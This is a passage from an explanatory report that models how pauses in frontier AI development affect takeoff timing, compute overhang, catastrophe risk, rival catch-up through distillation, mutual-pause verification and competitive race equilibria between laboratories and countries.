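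Gan's scenario makes the same two assumptions, so at any given level of capability, research speed doubles for every 12 months that pass. The research a company has done by month t, adjusted for the help it gets from its models, is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Completing takeoff in 18 months therefore takes 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units. If the company pauses for the first 12 months, it finishes when

2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83,

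which is month 23.2. A 12-month pause has delayed the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months.

Catching up takes time, so development regains less of the lost time when the pause starts later. By the same calculation, a 12-month pause that starts at month 12 delays the end of takeoff by 9.3 months. But if takeoff would have lasted 36 months at full speed, a 12-month pause at the start would delay its end by only 2 months.

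The company can also lose its lead temporarily, which the final date doesn't show. Just after the pause, it is still 12 months behind its original schedule, so a rival that needs ten months to catch up could overtake it then. Gan therefore counts the largest delay at any level of capability, here 12 months, against the deadline, rather than the final delay of 5.2 months.

The size of the overhang depends on how companies respond to a pause. Gan assumes they keep acquiring chips at the same rate. They might buy fewer if a halt reduces the expected profits from a new model, or more if they expect a race when the pause ends. The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers overhangs beyond chips, in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It finds that if advanced AI is close, pausing software improvements can greatly raise the maximum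 speed of a later takeoff, because developers can run more AI researchers from the start. A simulation would need a separate stock for each kind of overhang, since a pause may stop one while the others keep growing.

### What catching up does to risk

Because of the overhang, a pause at the start of Gan's scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing. The pause does add some danger, because the current model stays in use for longer.

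While the company waits, it runs the first model for 12 extra months at a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.0282 to total hazard. After the restart, the extra computing power lets it pass through each later stage more quickly, so it spends less time operating the more dangerous models, which cuts total hazard by 0.201. The company trains the same sequence of models either way, so the hazard from training them doesn't change. Overall, total hazard falls by 0.173, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 70.3%.

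A pause that starts later keeps a more dangerous model in use. By month 12.8, running the current model has a hazard of about 0.022 a month, nearly ten times the initial figure. Twelve months of waiting then add about 0.27 to total hazard, as much as the faster progress afterwards removes. Starting the pause any later raises the total. With Gan's formula, a pause that starts at month 15 would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 83%.

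These results rest on the assumption that the risk of each step in capability doesn't depend on how fast the company takes it. A company that trains models twice as fast has twice the monthly hazard from training, but for half as long. This assumption may understate the risk of fast progress, because a company in a hurry has less time to study one model before it trains the next, and may miss a warning sign.

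Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard from new technology proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Gan's assumption corresponds to ζ = 1. If ζ is above 1, running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. In a newer version of their paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they conclude that in that case faster growth increases the risk from the transition itself.

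Suppose ζ = 2, so that the danger of each step is proportional to how fast the company takes it, and the risk at full speed stays at 75%. Just after a 12-month pause at the start, the company moves twice as fast as it would have at the same capability, so each step is twice as dangerous. Over the rest of takeoff, the extra speed adds about 0.29 to total hazard, more than the 0.173 that the pause otherwise removes. The chance of catastrophe therefore rises to about 78% instead of falling to 70.3%. At a ζ of about 1.6, the pause leaves the risk unchanged. Neither paper contains this calculation, and nobody has measured ζ for AI, so a modeller should try values above and below 1.6.

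In the abstract of the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", so they aren't arguing for a halt. Technology can bring solutions to existing dangers, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. But if speed is dangerous in itself, steady, moderate progress is safer than a halt followed by rapid progress.

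Bostrom also worries about badly designed pauses, which he says "could do more harm than good". According to Mindplex, one of his reasons is that a compute overhang could make the eventual deployment of AI more explosive. For many parameter settings, he still prefers moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But in Gan's scenario such a late pause would be harmful if the company learned nothing from it, so Bostrom's strategy depends on safety research being productive at that stage.

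### Restarting at a limited pace

A rule can prevent the sprint by limiting the speed of development after the restart. The AI Futures Project would let training resume after its proposed pause, under limits such as the compute minimums. The minimum for safety research would start at around 5% of a company's compute, and regulators would raise it to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress.

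Such limits can delay development more than the pause itself does. If development in the worked example resumes at month 20 with no overhang, and under the full minimums, which multiply its speed by about 0.45, C reaches 10 at month 47 instead of month 32.1. A simulation that sets m back to 1 at the restart would omit most of the delay.

Gan's learn-then-replay policy uses the overhang for safety instead of speed. For up to a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and leaves capability at Automated Coder. It then follows its original development path at the original pace. After a year's pause, computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of it now takes an eighth. In the strictest version, the other seven eighths go to safety research and customers get none until takeoff is complete at month 30.

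A year of learning is enough, although the earlier calculation required a 17.2-month pause, because the company does extra safety research after the restart. Before any protection, the final model's hazard, including the danger of training it, is about 115 times the ceiling, so the company needs ln 115, or 4.74, units of knowledge. If safety research has 0.69 of its fitted productivity, the company gains 1.96 units during the year of learning and 2.78 during the 18 months of development. This is exactly the total needed, so 0.69 is the lowest productivity at which the policy keeps the final model's hazard within the ceiling. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario.

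The policy costs customers 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Over two years, they lose everything. The five-year figure looks modest because services become so much more valuable after takeoff. Less demanding versions leave some computing power for customers:

| Version | Lowest productivity that keeps the ceiling | Services lost over five years | Risk at fitted productivity |
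|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

A regulator who could show that safety research was at least as productive as Gan's fitted value could therefore choose the last version and spare customers most of the lost services. Without that evidence, only the first version leaves room for productivity to fall below that value. If half the knowledge goes out of date, even the first version needs a productivity of 1.07. In a 36-month takeoff, it needs only 0.59, but customers wait until month 48 and lose 43% of their services over five years.

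Learn-then-replay also restarts on a date set in advance. If safety research is less than 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, the company will resume on schedule and later exceed the ceiling. A modeller could combine the limited pace with a state-dependent restart, so that the company resumes only when it has gained enough knowledge and then goes no faster than its original path. The pause could then last longer than the deadline allows, or never end.

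The plan to use an eighth of the compute for development depends on computing power quadrupling during the year of learning. A real company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for that growth. Without it, following the original path would again take half of the company's compute, leaving much less for safety research.

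## What if only some developers pause?

Every rule so far has applied to a single developer, but takeoff depends on the capability frontier, which is the capability of the best model that anyone has. In a simulation with several developers, the frontier is the highest of their capability indexes:

frontier = max(C₁, C₂, …)

When the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing only until another developer catches up. Each developer therefore needs its own switch m and safeguard stock. The delay to takeoff depends mostly on the nearest rival that doesn't pause and on how much that rival was learning from the leader.

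### A rival six months behind

Suppose a second developer stays six months behind the leader in the worked example, on the same curve, and never pauses. The table shows the original run and the run in which capability grows 1.5 times as fast.

| | Original run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Months 13.2 to 20.0 | Months 8.8 to 20.0 |
| Rival reaches C = 4 at month | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| Rival's C when the leader restarts | 4.3 | 7.4 |
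| Leader reaches C = 10 at month | 32.1 | 28.1 |
| Rival reaches C = 10 at month | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| Delay to the frontier | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

In the original run, the rival reaches the threshold 0.8 months before the leader restarts. In the fast run it does so 5.2 months before, and by the time the leader restarts, the rival's model can do tasks about 11 times as long as the leader's.

A pause delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the rival's lag, whichever is shorter. This leader can't delay the frontier by more than six months, however long it waits. A simulation of the leader alone would overstate the delay by only 0.8 months in the original run, but it would not show that the first developer to pass C = 4 has no obligation to finish its safeguards.

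If the lag is uncertain, the program should draw a new one for each run. When every lag from 0 to 12 months is equally likely, the average delay in the original run is 4.9 months, compared with 6.0 months if every run used the average lag of six months.

A rule that binds both developers can still change who leads. If the rival has also been building safeguards since month 0, its stock also reaches 20 at month 20. It pauses for only 0.8 months, both developers restart at C = 4, and the leader loses its whole lead. If the rival began its safeguard work six months later, it has to wait until month 26, and the leader keeps its six-month lead.

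### Rivals that copy the leader

Unlike real followers, the rival in this example learns nothing from the leader. The AI Futures Project puts the lead of US companies over Chinese ones at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the US halted. It attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

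*Agreements Have a Clock*, in which Gan extends the takeoff model to two countries, turns this judgement into an equation:

follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower. Gan chose the parameters so that the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. This requires δ to be 10.6% a month and implies that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share. In a simpler version with constant research speed, the share ranges from 58% for an eight-month lead to 94% for a four-month lead.

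Catching up takes longer than the original lag because diffusion fades. As the follower approaches a halted leader, there is less left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch with its own research. If that research has a constant speed, catching up takes

ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. For a follower that gets four fifths of its progress by copying, u = 4 and the catch-up time is about twice the lag. For one that copies nothing, the two are equal.

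The same equation can describe the rival in the worked example. If the rival is six months behind when the leader pauses, and 81% of its progress then comes from copying, it needs 12.6 months to catch up. The rival has only reached C = 3.4 when the leader restarts, so the pause delays the frontier by the full 6.8 months. The pause also slows the rival, which reaches C = 4 at about month 23 instead of month 19. In the fast run, the rival takes 12.7 months to catch up, which is longer than the leader's 11.2-month pause.

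### Does a unilateral pause give away the lead?

The usual objection to pausing alone, that a less careful rival will take over, is correct if the rival does its own research, as the first version of the example shows. If the rival depends on copying the developer that pauses, the pause takes away much of what it was using to advance.

The AI Futures Project accepts that China might overtake the US if the US stayed paused, but says the US could speed up again if that became imminent. It also argues that racing may not protect the lead. US companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. Slowing capability research while improving security might give the US a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI.

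On Gan's numbers, the leader has a lot of room to slow down without stopping. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research moves at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader can put just 0.85% of its compute into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, and still stay ahead until it completes takeoff. If the leader puts in only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Better security would let the leader slow down further, because halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

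These results depend on the 81% figure. If the follower copied nothing and kept up through its own research, it would catch a halted leader in six months, and a leader would have to move much faster to stay ahead. A modeller should vary the share of copying as well as the lag, because two followers with the same lag can have very different catch-up times.

### When the leader's caution raises global risk

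In the two-country model, either country's AI can cause a catastrophe. The follower never slows down, and its safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The next table splits the global chance of catastrophe by the country where it starts. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| What the leader does | Global chance of catastrophe | Starts with the leader | Starts with the follower |
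|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Stays under a risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Puts 5% of compute in capability research and 25% in safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

The ceiling that cuts a lone developer's risk from 75% to 65% raises global risk from 80% to 97% when a follower is racing.

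This happens because the ceiling slows the leader only late in takeoff. The follower keeps advancing and comes within 1.5 months of the leader, so two countries spend a long time with very capable systems. The compute minimums in the fourth row spread the delay over all levels of capability and add safety research from the start.

Under compute minimums, however, more delay can increase global risk. If the leader cuts capability research from 5% to 0.85%, global risk rises from 41% to 67%, and the follower accounts for 64 of those 67 percentage points.

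All these figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If each country's danger instead continues until it completes its own takeoff, the global risk is 99% in the race, 99% with the ceiling, 94% with the pause and 86% with the compute minimums, which reverses the ranking of the pause and the minimums. A modeller has to specify what happens to the other developers when one completes takeoff, and should report global risk as well as the risk from the company that follows the rule.

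### Why a mutual pause gets harder to maintain

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. In the two-country model, a follower that secretly restarted at the beginning of a mutual pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it restarted 12 months into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and if it restarted after 24 months, it would need 5.7.

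Compute overhang causes this. Both countries keep adding chips, so by month 24 the follower's own research would run four times as fast as it did at the start. Diffusion doesn't speed up this way, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters.

An agreement that allows inspectors a year to discover cheating would therefore give the follower enough time to overtake the leader. If the follower secretly restarted at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the one-year standard, but the follower would have passed the leader more than a month earlier.

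More inspections could compensate, but they are costly. Gan models two governments that each prefer a mutual pause to a race, but would most like to advance secretly while the other waits. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster to deter it, until the inspections cost more than a government gains from the agreement. In the main example, this happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it would prevent any agreement from starting. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would stop being worthwhile at month 10.9.

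Gan chose the governments' payoffs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same calibration, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would be overtaken but still complete takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less from cheating.

A simulation of a mutual pause should recalculate the catch-up time at every step and compare it with the time needed to discover cheating and respond. Once the catch-up time is shorter, the simulation could give the agreement some monthly chance of collapse. The simulation should also allow for an agreement that limits chips, because the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay constant if neither country's computing power grew.

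### Pausing only with a sufficient lead

A developer may promise to pause only if it is far enough ahead, as Anthropic does in one of its two remaining pledges. The trigger then has to read two quantities, capability and lead. In the worked example, the lead can be the number of months the rival would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped. With a minimum lead of three months, the rules become:

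```
if running, C ≥ 4, S < 20 and lead > 3:   m = 0
if paused and (S ≥ 20 or lead ≤ 3):       m = 1
```

A pausing developer's lead over a rival that copies nothing shrinks by a month for every month of the pause. The table shows the original run for several lags.

| Rival's lag | Length of pause | Safeguards finished when it ends | Delay to the frontier | Delay without the lead condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
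| 2 months | No pause | – | None | 2.0 months |
| 4 months | 1.0 months | 71% | 1.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months | 81% | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 9 months | 6.0 months | 96% | 6.0 months | 6.8 months |
| 12 months | 6.8 months | 100% | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |

The pause disappears when two developers pass the threshold within weeks of each other, even though neither may have finished its safeguards. But the leader never falls behind. The effect of this on safety depends on whether the leader is more careful than the rival after both have passed the threshold, so the simulation needs a separate hazard for each developer.

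The definition of the lead matters as much as the minimum. The copying rival is also six months behind but would need 12.6 months to catch up, so under these rules the leader completes its full 6.8-month pause. A company that considered only the six-month lag, and expected it to shrink by a month each month, would end its pause after three months.

A developer also has to estimate its lead, which is hard because rivals hide their best models. Suppose it will pause only if it is 95% confident that its lead exceeds three months, and its estimate has a standard error of two months. It then needs an estimated lead of at least 6.3 months, so it would not pause at an estimate of six. Under a "cannot rule out" rule for capability, by contrast, poor information about the developer's own model makes a pause more likely. A policy that requires both conditions could meet the capability condition early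 and still rarely lead to a pause, because the lead condition is seldom met.

### How rivals respond

In the cases so far, rivals ignore the leader's pause, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets them respond to it. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. When they race, each devotes 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

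If one laboratory cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the three together, the other two slow only to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the cut, so one laboratory acting alone achieves 27% of the possible reduction. With a smaller prize, the rivals would instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

The worked example with the rival that copies nothing shows the effect of both responses. A cut from 50% to 35% of compute lowers research speed by about 16%, because speed scales with the square root of compute. If the rival slows by that much when the leader pauses, it reaches C = 4 at month 20.4, just after the leader restarts, and the pause delays the frontier by the full 6.8 months. If the rival speeds up by a fifth instead, it reaches C = 10 at month 28.3, and the delay falls to 3.0 months.

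UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more encouraging model, in which competitors slow down if one company can convincingly commit to doing so. The paper itself, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), makes the narrower claim that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, expressed as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Disaster, which ends both companies' profits, is possible only while the frontier is above the threshold. The leader's best plan again depends on the size of its lead and how far the frontier is above the threshold. The leader may race to a certain distance above the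 threshold and then pause until the threshold or the rival catches up.

Whether such restraint can last depends on what it costs. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If both companies slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is more. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as an equivalent constant hazard and compare it with these two costs:

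- Below the lower cost, companies that are level with each other and with safety can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between the two costs, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- Above the higher cost, racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium, but slowing down still is.

In one of their examples, where the costs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, the same technology and profits can produce either a race or a joint slowdown. A leader that slows down against a rival determined to race earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down. A modeller should therefore simulate both outcomes.

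Tan disagrees that greater danger discourages racing. In Tan's model, a catastrophe harms both companies equally whoever causes it, so the risk cancels out when a company compares moving first with letting its rival do so. A larger catastrophe then widens the range of cases in which companies deploy AI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Simulating a rival that becomes more cautious as danger grows therefore means assuming an answer to a question on which theorists disagree.

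Secrecy makes joint restraint harder. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could race before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the cheater gains a lead of (1 − g) times this delay. If safety advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. When the danger is moderate, a joint slowdown survives only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay. In a simulation, each developer should therefore respond to the last capability its rival revealed, which may be months behind the rival's true C.
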